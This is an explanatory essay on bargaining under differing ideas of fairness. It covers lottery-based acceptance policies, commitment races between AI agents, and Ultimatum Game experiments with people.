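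A reader of Samin's essay suggested a simpler rule: accept with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. The proposer still does best by offering half. But the responder would accept $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time, and if it applied the rule literally, it would reject half of all equal splits. Samin replied that the fair policy accepts each unfair offer as often as a responder can without becoming exploitable.

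The lottery has an advantage over a firm minimum of $5 when the players don't already agree that $5 is fair. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* doubted that the lottery was better, since a firm minimum gives a calculating proposer just as good a reason to offer $5, and the lottery may tempt an optimist to make a low offer and hope it is accepted. That is a reasonable criticism if both players already agree that $5 is fair.

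### Two honest agents who disagree

Suppose offers can now be in cents. The responder thinks $5 is fair, and the proposer sincerely thinks $4.80 is, perhaps because the proposer did slightly more work to earn the money. The proposer offers $4.80, and the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/5.20, or 96%. On average the proposer gets about $5.00 and the responder about $4.62, so together they lose about 38 cents of the $10. If the responder had refused any offer below $5, they would have lost the whole $10.

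More generally, if the offer is d dollars less than the responder thinks fair, the average loss is 10d/(5 + d), or about 2d when d is small. On average, the proposer gets roughly the $5 that the responder considered fair and the responder gets less than the offer, so the policy costs the responder a little.

Real disputes can involve many issues at once, which leaves far more room for disagreement than dividing a single sum of money. A commenter on Samin's essay worried that in such disputes the fair policy could be almost as wasteful as never giving in, unless agents revise their idea of fairness when others keep refusing them. But an agent that revises its standard under pressure may become exploitable again. Samin would let children converge on a shared idea of fairness as they learn how much work different tasks take, but thinks a mature agent dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise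 its standard at all.

The policy also works poorly when proposers can make repeated offers. If a responder applies the table afresh to each offer, a proposer who offers $1, then $2, and so on up to $5 until one is accepted will average $8.33, leaving the responder $1.67. Refusing all unfair offers after the first doesn't fix this. As a contributor to the discussion of Samin's essay pointed out, a proposer could offer $1, which would be accepted about half the time, and otherwise settle for an equal split, averaging about $7. The responder could instead refuse every early offer and use the lottery only on the final one. That works against a proposer who is just haggling, but some proposers improve their offers for honest reasons, such as losing another buyer, and the responder can't always tell the difference.

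### When refusal costs more than the money

In the earlier example of war over territory, both sides lost more than the deal when one refused. Suppose a refusal here costs each side a further L dollars. An offer of x is now worth q(10 − x) − (1 − q)L to the proposer. The responder can keep this below 5 by accepting with a probability just under (5 + L)/(10 − x + L).

For an offer of $4, compare a refusal that costs nothing extra with one that costs each side $90.

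| | L = 0 | L = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probability | 5/6, or 83.3% | 95/96, or 99.0% |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 6 | 1 in 96 |
| Joint loss if the deal fails | $10 | $190 |
| Average joint loss | $1.67 | $1.98 |
| Proposer's average | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Responder's average | $3.33 | $3.02 |

Failure is a sixteenth as likely in the second case but nineteen times as costly, so the average loss is about the same. The average loss from a $4 offer never exceeds $2, however large L becomes. This limit is reassuring if the players meet many times and the losses even out, but less so if the one failure in 96 is a war that neither side survives.

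The calculation also depends on the responder knowing what a refusal would cost the proposer. If the responder believes the figure is $90 but it is really zero, a $4 offer earns the proposer $5.94 on average, more than a fair offer would. Yudkowsky similarly warns that letting someone buy only half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price is no penalty if they can get the same offer next door and end up with just as many paperclips for less money.

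Samin extends the lottery to threats and commitments in general. In Chicken, suppose one driver has visibly committed to daring, and the other thinks the fair outcome is for both to swerve, which gives each a payoff of 0. If the second driver swerves with probability s, the first averages s − 10(1 − s), which is below 0 as long as s is under 10/11. So the second driver should swerve just under 91% of the time, which leaves the first slightly worse off than if both had swerved. The second driver then averages about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for never swerving.

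Samin argues that it doesn't matter how early the other side committed. For example, a rock with "$9" painted on it stands for a player who will keep $9 whatever happens. A responder who follows the fair policy accepts the remaining $1 a little under five times in nine, so the rock averages less than $5. Samin concludes that advanced AIs would usually cooperate and almost never race to commit first. DiGiovanni objects that the other side may not choose its policy in response to yours.

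One commenter asked what such an agent should do about an actual boulder rolling toward its car. It should obviously swerve, but then other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that the agent should swerve for a boulder that nobody sent but not for one that exists because someone expected drivers to swerve, which requires the agent to tell the two apart.

### Descending offers

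Yudkowsky had proposed a version of the idea without lotteries in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who can read each other's code and make binding agreements. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating in every round gives them (12, 12), and defecting in every round gives them (8, 8).

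Suppose Row considers (12, 12) fair, but Column will agree only to a deal in which Column defects once and Row never does. That gives Row 9 and Column 14. Refusing leaves Row with 8 instead of 9, but Row should still refuse, because otherwise every agent that can read Row's code will offer the same deal.

Column might instead honestly think that (11, 13) is fair. Row shouldn't accept that either, since it would reward Column for a self-serving idea of fairness. But Row can accept (10, 11), because Column then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with Row, and so gains nothing from its different standard. Column can accept (10, 11) too, because Row gets less than the 11 that Column thought fair. Each side believes the other has been unreasonable, but both are better off than at (8, 8).

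To find such deals, each agent makes a list of outcomes it will accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Both agents lose with each step down, and the one making the list loses more. The list should stop well before the no-deal outcome. If the agents' ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, the lists meet at an outcome both accept.

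A commenter on the essay came close to the later lottery by suggesting that Row accept (11, 13) 80% of the time and fall back on (8, 8) otherwise. Row then averages 10.4 and Column 12, which is what Column would have got at Row's fair outcome. The lottery creates deals that are slightly bad for both sides when none are available directly. The $10 game needs a lottery because every accepted split hands out all the money.

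### Armstrong's variant

In another comment, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the *other* considers its fair share. In the example, Column thinks Row should get 11 and Row thinks Column should get 12, so the outcome is (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Armstrong argued that no scheme could improve on this if each agent refuses to let the other have more than it thinks the other's fair share is. In the $10 game with the 20-cent disagreement, the responder would get $4.80 and the proposer $5.00, and they would throw away 20 cents instead of losing an average of 38 cents.

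An agent's claim here affects only the other's payoff, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating but can also hurt the other side at no loss to itself. A proposer who believes that the responder deserves $4.80 could say $1 instead and still collect $5. One commenter used "pirates" to mean agents who, when two outcomes are equally good for them, choose the one that is worse for the other side. An agent without that preference could still use its power over the other's payoff for blackmail. Armstrong acknowledged that this danger exists when agents negotiate over the gains that the scheme leaves unclaimed.

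Yudkowsky's descending offers avoid this by reducing what the other side gets for each step away from fairness, and the reduction can be small. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes his scheme, gives an example in which two players could each get 1 by cooperating fully. Each thinks that it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. Under both conditions, each player gets about 0.77. Armstrong's variant would give each 0.8, so each player loses about 0.03 to the protection against pirates and 0.2 to the inflated claims.

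DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a similar device for programs that renegotiate after a failed deal. A program can announce that it will accept its favourite outcome and any outcome that is worse than that one for both sides. In their meeting example, two programs that do this can agree on the slot worth 1 to each person, when otherwise there would be no meeting.

### Where the standard of fairness comes from

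All these schemes take a standard of fairness as given. In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky openly assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asks how to use it. An equal split looks obvious in the $10 game only because both players' payoffs are counted in dollars. Payoffs in game theory have no common unit, and measuring one player's in cents doesn't change what that player wants. If the responder's payoffs were in cents and the proposer's in dollars, equal numbers would give the responder about 10 cents and the proposer about $9.90. One reader proposed maximising the product of the two players' gains compared with no deal, which gives $5 each whatever the units. That is still a choice of standard, and an agent with a different one can run the same lottery.

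The same arithmetic works for a greedy responder. A responder who thinks $9 is fair can accept a lower offer of $x with a probability just under 1/(10 − x), which means accepting an equal split only about one time in five. A proposer who maximizes its expected payoff against this responder will offer $9. Yudkowsky's proposer would offer $9 at most 55% of the time, which keeps the responder's average below $5. This gives the responder a reason to settle for $5, but only if it expects proposers to behave that way.

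Yudkowsky thinks agents could converge on a standard of fairness because nobody gains by departing from it. If others think you deserve $5, you can't do better by claiming more, and you lose by claiming less. But the same would hold for $4 or $6 if everyone else used that figure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) looks for ways to limit the damage from failed bargaining without a shared idea of fairness, on the grounds that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on one.

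## The view that capable agents can still make incompatible demands

Several researchers who study conflict between AI systems argue that two very capable agents could each make the demand that looks best beforehand and still end up at war. This outcome is wasteful *ex post*, judged by how things turned out, because every party would have preferred some agreement. Even so, each party may have chosen well *ex ante*, judged by what it knew when it chose.

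### When daring looks worth the risk

In Chicken, a driver does better on average by daring if they think the chance that the other driver will dare is below 1/K, which is 10% when K = 10. If Row and Column each put that chance at 5%, both are right to dare given their beliefs. Each expects an average payoff of 0.45 from daring, but because both dare, they each get −10.

Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls this *miscoordination*. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Rational agents can also fight because they have private information about their strength, or because they can't make binding promises of peace. Agents that could inspect each other's code and bind themselves to treaties might overcome both problems. But Clifton thinks they could still miscoordinate, because agents sometimes have to commit before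 they know what others have committed to.

Both drivers in the example are badly wrong, since each sees a 5% chance that the other will dare, when the other is certain to. If drivers were right on average about how often others dare, they would return to the mixed equilibrium, where only 1% of games end in a crash. But if half the drivers in a population put the chance below 10% and so dare, a quarter of games end in a crash and the average payoff falls to −2.5. The argument for pessimism therefore depends on whether capable agents would have accurate beliefs about each other.

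In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni (2026) doubts that capable agents would predict each other accurately. They might learn to do so from each other's past behaviour, and the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a theorem in 1993 on how rational learning can lead players to a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that Column's past decisions depended on what it then believed about others, and those beliefs have probably changed since. Those decisions may also have involved much lower stakes, or disputes in which some authority kept order. Row has no obvious way to infer from them what Column will do in a dispute that could end in war.

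Row might instead predict Column's move by asking what it would do in Column's place. DiGiovanni cites the economist David Pearce, who pointed out in 1984 that this works only if Column has just one rational choice. Chicken has two pure equilibria, and rationality alone doesn't select one. DiGiovanni thinks it is more realistic to picture several groups of rational agents, whose members can predict one another but not outsiders.

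The more destructive the crash, the more confident a driver must be that the other will swerve before it makes sense to dare. At K = 1,000, the driver must be more than 99.9% sure. DiGiovanni accepts that aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones and doesn't expect them to be the norm. But AIs could differ greatly from one another, and some might have beliefs or preferences extreme enough to make the risk seem worthwhile. Clifton's examples are spite, which makes a crash less bad for the spiteful driver, and a taste for risk. Unforgiving agents are a more extreme case, because they would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred deal. Two such agents that want different deals behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

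### Commitment races

Besides guessing what the other will do, a driver can try to influence the other through a *commitment*, a binding choice of future behaviour made before the other's choice is known or settled. If Row visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window, Column does best to swerve. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that Column has the same reason to throw out its own wheel first. If both do so before seeing the other do it, they crash.

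Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about consequences as both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, so two agents could both be first even if they committed years apart.

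In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, which is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. In the ordinary $10 game, both solutions give each party $5. But suppose the second party has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution still gives each party $5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $6.67 and the second $3.33, two-thirds of each party's maximum. If the first party insists on $6.67 and the second on $5, their demands total $11.67, which is more than the $10 available. When Kokotajlo's two AIs meet, neither can back down, and they go to war.

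Kokotajlo argues that agents would all be better off if everyone thought longer before committing, but that each gains by committing earlier than the others. Even a wise agent that foresees this problem may therefore commit before it knows enough to choose its commitment well.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless only because she couldn't bind herself to it. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people and may care less about their reputation. Kokotajlo adds that people do fight when no authority restrains them. Still, he doesn't regard disastrous commitments as the default outcome and is unsure how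 big the problem is.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) took the opposite view of artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argued that an agent can easily resist the influence of another agent's commitments by making its own before simulating that agent. Four days after posting the essay, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Committing before simulating the other agent protects an agent from pressure, but if both agents do this, each can commit to more than the other will allow.

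### Why an agent might choose not to look

Software agents might have a way to avoid the race. If Column can read Row's program before choosing its own, it can ask for whatever Row leaves, and the two demands will be compatible. But DiGiovanni explains why Column might not want to read it. Suppose both agents trust a server on which Row has registered its program, and the program can check whether Column read it before committing. If Column did, it probably meant to adapt to whatever it found, so Row has a reason to demand more.

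In the $10 game, suppose Column is sure that Row's program demands $8 from anyone who looks first, but is less sure what it demands from anyone who doesn't. If Column looks, it gets $2. If Column commits blindly to demanding $5, it gets $5 when Row's program demands $5 and nothing when the program demands more. Not looking is better on average if Column thinks the chance of a compatible demand is above 40%. At 60%, Column expects $3 from not looking but accepts a 40% chance of no deal.

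Column could instead write a program that starts with an ambitious demand and lowers it if the two programs' demands are incompatible. But DiGiovanni points out that Row can write its program to demand more from any program that backs down. If Column expects this, it may prefer a program that doesn't back down.

An agent may even have a reason to avoid learning information, as DiGiovanni (2026) explains in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. Suppose Row wants to follow a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet credibly commit to it. In the meantime, Column might commit to a high demand, but only if it expects Row to find out and adjust. Row can discourage this by blocking its own access to that information. But Column may do the same, and by the time they learn about each other's commitments, one may have locked in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other a demand for 70%.

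A small overlap between demands doesn't have to be a disaster. A commenter on DiGiovanni's model imagines that both sides have committed to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose six points in total over a two-point overlap. Larger overlaps lead to much larger losses under the same rule. If both had demanded 60%, each would be left with 20%.

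Some advocates of the fair policy think updateless agents don't need commitments at all. Their policy doesn't depend on who committed first, so they gain nothing by rushing to bind themselves. DiGiovanni agreed in 2023 that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those an agent makes only because it hasn't thought of some impartial way to divide the gains. An updateless agent would also have to convince others that it is updateless.

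Two updateless agents would be back in simultaneous Chicken. Each refuses to let its policy depend on the other's demand when that would weaken its bargaining position, so neither responds to the other's choice. If Row's policy is to drive on regardless, it does so even after seeing Column throw its steering wheel onto the road. That policy looked best to Row if, before learning anything about Column, Row put the chance of Column daring below 1/K. Row and Column need not have started with the same beliefs.

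Two agents might also avoid incompatible demands if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. If both drivers in Chicken knew this, they would swerve, because the only alternative would be for both to crash. DiGiovanni thinks that following the same decision theory isn't enough to make agents this similar. Two agents with the same theory could still understand the dispute differently, notice different evidence, take different shortcuts in their calculations or have different information when they commit.

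### Objections to the fair policy

DiGiovanni objected in 2023 that the fair policy prevents conflict only if nearly every agent in a high-stakes dispute adopts it, or if the other side chooses the best response to it.

Suppose a proposer believes that nine in ten responders accept any offer and that the rest follow the fair policy, accepting $2 about 62% of the time. It expects an offer of $2 to earn about $7.70 on average, so it commits to that offer. If the responder follows the fair policy, the deal fails about 38% of the time. The proposer would have earned slightly more on average by offering $5, but it learns this only after committing.

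A responder that follows the fair policy doesn't adjust it to suit the proposer, because doing so would let proposers exploit it. DiGiovanni argues that a proposer can reason in the same way and may commit to a high demand, expecting most responders to comply. A commenter on Samin's essay argued similarly that an agent making a threat and its target each want the other to adapt. The commenter thought some factors, such as cooperation among targets, might favour the target, but others might favour the threatener.

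The fair policy still makes failure less likely, since a responder with a firm minimum of $5 would have refused the $2 offer every time. DiGiovanni objects to the stronger claim that the policy solves the whole problem even if not everyone else adopts it.

A different problem with Yudkowsky's descending offers is that an agent may prefer not to make them. DiGiovanni imagines a bargain between Friendly, an AI that shares human values, and Clippy, one that doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a fight. It also thinks Friendly would demand more if both agreed to make descending offers, because Friendly would no longer fear the worst kind of conflict.

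In the $10 game, suppose Clippy thinks that without descending offers it would keep $7 nine times in ten and otherwise lose $5 in a fight, for an average of $5.80. If Clippy expects only about $5 from descending offers, it will opt out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out. DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder than verifying an ordinary promise, because that demand is hypothetical.

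The argument resumed in 2026, in a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. Samin expected smart agents using logical decision theory to solve the problem straightforwardly, without needing details about bargaining, and cited the essay on giving in to threats. DiGiovanni answered that the essay shows only that another agent wouldn't commit to a threat if it *knew* it was facing the fair policy, and that the agent might have expected a different policy when it committed.

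Samin's argument relies on agents seeing that they gain nothing by threatening a follower of the fair policy, and so not making such threats. They have to see this before they commit, but DiGiovanni's examples suggest they may have reasons not to check the other agent's policy first. Samin's conclusion would still hold if agents could predict without checking that the other agent follows the fair policy, for instance because every sufficiently intelligent agent adopts it. DiGiovanni doubts that they all would.

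### Why intelligence and alignment may not be enough

DiGiovanni doubts that very capable agents will come to use similar bargaining methods. In most fields they should, because some methods work better than others, but in bargaining a method's success depends on the other agents. Tough demands do well against agents that give in and badly against other tough agents. AIs that learned to bargain with different counterparts could each be very good at bargaining with familiar ones and still clash with each other.

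Agreeing on how to bargain wouldn't easily solve the problem either. In the example of the party with no use for more than $5, choosing the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution over the Nash solution moves $1.67 from the second party to the first. The choice of rule is therefore a bargaining problem too, and so is the choice of a procedure for selecting the rule. Torges calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down". Reasonable agents might solve them by working out a fair rule together, but Torges sees no guarantee that training will produce agents that do this.

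Knowing more can even make agreement harder. Torges cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know all the efficient deals from the start will concentrate on getting the one that suits them best. If they don't know these deals, they have a reason to explore together and may settle for an inefficient deal that avoids a stalemate. Similarly, Torges suggests that AI developers may be better placed to reach an agreement than the more capable systems they build, because developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour whom but can already see that war would be bad for everyone.

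Clifton suggests that early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or anticipate future disputes. Better tools for making commitments wouldn't necessarily help, because agents whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

A reader of the Center's 2026 agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work out the solution themselves. DiGiovanni replied that they probably would use the remedies the agenda describes, but that an AI or a human overseer might mistakenly rule these out first.

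An AI aligned with its developer's wishes tries to do what the developer wants, so if two developers want the same resource, their AIs will be in dispute over it too, however well aligned they are. Torges compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and both would probably have preferred even complete surrender, but they still came close to war. Torges argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent wouldn't have guaranteed a peaceful outcome, because each could still have insisted on terms the other would refuse.

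Clifton therefore suggests preparing the people who oversee aligned AIs, for example with a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. It would be enough for the first aligned systems to avoid catastrophic commitments until they had thought the bargaining problem through, so the manual wouldn't have to solve it.

DiGiovanni nonetheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones, which makes aggressive demands riskier. In 2026 DiGiovanni also rejected the idea that incompatible demands are inevitable or that rationality requires them. DiGiovanni objects that the usual arguments for optimism are overconfident and lead people to undervalue technical work on preventing such conflicts.

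## What people do in both games and what their refusals show

For more than forty years, economists have watched people play the Ultimatum Game, and people regularly turn down money. How often and when they do so is evidence on whether a threat to refuse can work between strangers who have no reputation to protect and no way to commit to refusing in advance. This evidence comes only from people, since nobody has observed two ideally rational agents bargaining.

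The first experiment began with a grant of 1,000 German marks, which the economist Werner Güth received in 1977, in his first month as a professor in Cologne. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that he wanted the simplest bargaining game he could find. Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the results in 1982. According to Falk's lecture notes, *Bargaining experiments*, proposers in 21 pairs divided 4 or 10 marks and offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered exactly half. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, closer to the classical prediction, and only two proposers offered an equal split. Responders refused five of the 21 offers in this second session, leaving those proposers with nothing.

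Later experiments found much the same. Falk pools 875 observations from several countries, in which 71% of offers gave the responder 40% to 50% of the money and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, and the acceptance rate falls quickly toward zero for offers below 20%. Societies differ, and CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* describes responders in Papua New Guinea who commonly refused offers of more than half the money.

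### What a low offer earns

In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015), students accepted 96% of offers of $5 out of $10, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers, 27% of $2 offers and 20% of $1 offers. These rates often come up in discussions of rational bargaining. The 306 students, at a Californian university, all received the same 20 offers, four of each size, and were told that each came from a different earlier participant. They knew that the researchers would pay some of them, chosen at random, according to their answers.

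The proposer's average earnings from an offer are its acceptance rate multiplied by the amount the proposer keeps. The table compares the students with a responder who follows the fair policy, accepting unfair offers at a rate just low enough that the proposer earns more by making a fair one.

| Offer | Students who accepted | Fair policy accepts (just under) | Proposer's average against the students | Average joint loss, students | Average joint loss, fair policy |
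|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% (always) | $4.80 | $0.40 | $0 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 | $2.10 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 | $5.50 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 27% | 62% | $2.16 | $7.30 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 | $8.00 | $4.44 |

The equal split paid best, but only six cents better than an offer of $4. That difference is well within sampling error, since the spread in the students' answers leaves the average for the $4 offer uncertain by about 12 cents either way. Güth and Kocher report a similar near-tie in the wider literature, where the best offer is either half or about 40%.

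The two kinds of responder differ on offers below $4. Against the fair policy, a proposer who offers $3 averages just under $5 and so loses almost nothing by having a different idea of fairness. Against the students, the same proposer averages $3.15. The students refused $3 offers 55% of the time, when about 30% would have made them unprofitable, and they refused $2 offers almost twice as often as deterrence required. The presence of pushovers who accept nearly anything can't explain why the average is so harsh. Other responders do have to be harsher to compensate for them, but these rates are averages over all the students, pushovers included.

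The students don't seem to have decided at random. Each of them saw four $2 offers. If every student had accepted each offer with a 27% chance, the share accepted would have varied between students with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The actual standard deviation was 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.44, which would occur if every student accepted all four or none. Most students apparently had a fixed rule for $2 offers, and the rule differed between students. A proposer who meets a stranger faces the same odds whether responders follow different fixed rules or each decide at random, as in Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed strategies.

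These rates depend a lot on the set-up. In an earlier study, Calvillo and Burgeno gave 184 students from the same pool a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted, twice the rate among students who saw 20 offers. Perhaps $2 looks worse next to several offers of $5. Even at 54%, a proposer who offered $2 would average only $4.34. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011) studied another sample of about 400 people and found that 98% accepted an equal split, 45% accepted an offer of 30%, 17% accepted 20%, and 11% accepted 10%. With $10 to divide, those offers would earn the proposer $4.90, $3.15, $1.36 and $0.99 on average.

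### Generosity or fear

Proposers might offer 40% because they are generous or because they expect responders to refuse a smaller offer. Experimenters separate these motives with the Dictator Game, in which the responder has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Falk describes a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues in which the most common gift was nothing when real money was at stake, although a fair number of people still gave about half.

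Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used a different variant in 1995, the *impunity game*, in which a refusal destroys only the responder's share and the proposer keeps the rest. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that pure self-interest predicts. Bolton and Zwick also tested whether proposers make decent offers in the ordinary game to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter. They hid individual choices from the experimenter, and offers stayed about the same. Some people are generous, then, but responders in the Ultimatum Game get most of their share because their refusal would also destroy the proposer's.

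This supports the claim that refusal brings fair offers, but the benefit goes to other responders, who face proposers that expect refusals. A responder who refuses $2 from a stranger in an anonymous game doesn't get a better offer afterward. Responders therefore have a collective action problem, since each would earn more by accepting any offer, but as a group they would do worse if they all did. Those who refuse low offers help to solve this problem at their own expense, so something other than the money must motivate them.

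### A dislike of unequal outcomes

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own money but also dislike inequality, especially when they are the one behind. With two players, a person's payoff in their model is:

own money − a × (how far the other is ahead) − b × (how far the other is behind)

Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. The weight a measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and b measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and is less than 1.

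Suppose a proposer offers a share s of the money, less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − a(1 − 2s) to the responder. Refusing is worth zero, because both players then have nothing and neither is ahead. The responder accepts if

s ≥ a(1 − 2s), which rearranges to s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

A responder with a = 0 accepts any offer. In the $10 game, the minimum acceptable offer is $2.50 for a = 0.5, $3.33 for a = 1 and $4.44 for a = 4. It stays below $5 for any a, so the model cannot explain why the Californian students refused 4% of equal splits.

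From earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that about 30% of people have a = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. With that mix, responders would always accept $5, and would accept $4 in 90% of cases, $3 in 60%, and $2 or $1 in 30%. The students accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. They refused every offer a little more often than predicted, but the fit is good for numbers chosen sixteen years earlier.

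In this model, a refusal is rational because the responder's payoffs include more than dollars. To a responder with a = 1, accepting $2 is worth 2 − 6 = −4, less than the 0 from refusing, so the threat to refuse is credible and survives backward induction. Defenders of the classical view can therefore adopt the model without giving up their reasoning. Deals fail because the proposer can't observe a stranger's a. A proposer who knew it would offer just above the responder's minimum, and no deal would fail.

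The model also accounts for an experiment in which people accepted extreme inequality. Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth had nine proposers compete to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Falk reports that the average offer started at $8.90 out of $10 and soon approached the full $10. Proposers who hate being behind can't prevent it by making a low offer, because one of the others will make a high offer and win, so they might as well try to win too.

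### What else the proposer could have done

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder's choice depends only on the final division, so a responder should treat an offer of $2 the same way however it came about. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this with four games in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). In each game, the proposer could offer to keep 8 of 10 points and give the responder 2, but the alternative to that offer differed.

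| The proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None (8–2 again) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

The refusal rate fell by four-fifths between the first row and the last. It would have been the same in every row if only the outcome mattered. A person who gives you 2 has treated you badly if they could have given you 5, but has been as kind as the rules allow if their only alternative was to give you nothing.

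The first row is the 5-or-2 game, in which offering 2 earns the proposer fewer points on average than an equal split if the chance of refusal is above 37.5%. At 44%, a proposer who offered 2 would average about 4.4 points, compared with 5 from an equal split, so the threat of refusal was enough to make the low offer worse, but only by a small margin.

These refusal rates roughly match what deterrence would require. Refusing 2 can only discourage a proposer who could have offered more, and people refuse most when an equal split was available. But 18% of responders still refused when the proposer had no choice and a refusal couldn't have discouraged anything. A plain dislike of inequality would explain those refusals. Both motives seem to be present, and Falk and colleagues conclude only that models based entirely on the distribution of money can't capture the whole behaviour.

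People also accept lower offers from a machine than from a person who stands to gain. In 1995 the psychologist Sally Blount asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept. The average was just under $3 when another participant with money at stake chose the division, and a little over $1 when a random device chose it. *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports that people are more likely to accept a 9–1 split if it results from chance or if the rules forced the proposer to be unfair. Without being taught any decision theory, people seem to draw a distinction close to Samin's between a boulder that happens to be rolling toward a car and one that somebody sent.

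### Refusals that punish nobody

The impunity game is a harder test because none of the motives so far gives the responder a reason to refuse. Suppose a responder is offered $2 out of $10. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting is worth 2 − 6a. Refusing leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with $8, which is worth −8a to the responder. Accepting is better by 2 + 2a, so the people who hate inequality most have the strongest reason to accept. Refusing also can't punish the proposer or deter low offers, because the proposer keeps the $8 either way.

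Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders still turned down unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary game. The rate was similar in a private version, where responders couldn't use a refusal to show the proposer they were angry. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) also reports some refusals in private, though fewer than in public.

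Yamagishi and colleagues explain this by *emotional commitment*. An angry responder refuses without working out whether they gain by it. Anger is therefore useful, because it makes the threat to refuse $2 credible when it would be empty from a calculating responder. On this account, anger acts as a crude commitment device, and it leads people to refuse even in the impunity game, where refusing achieves nothing.

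In 2012 the same group published *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, which compared how the same people behaved in the Ultimatum Game, the Dictator Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of trust. Refusing unfair offers wasn't associated with generosity or cooperation in any of the other games. This challenged another common reading of refusals, that people who punish unfairness also reward kindness. The group suggested that many people refuse because they don't want to accept an inferior position. If so, a proposer can't assume that a tough responder will be fair when the roles are reversed.

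Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, dispute the emotional account. They point out that Yamagishi's group used preset offers in some experiments, and that participants who doubt there is a real proposer may behave differently. In their own experiment, real proposers chose between splitting the money equally and keeping 80%. Only the responders knew whether a refusal would cost the proposer anything, so proposers couldn't make worse offers when it wouldn't. Each person played 48 games, 24 of each kind, with changing partners, and didn't learn the results of individual games until the end.

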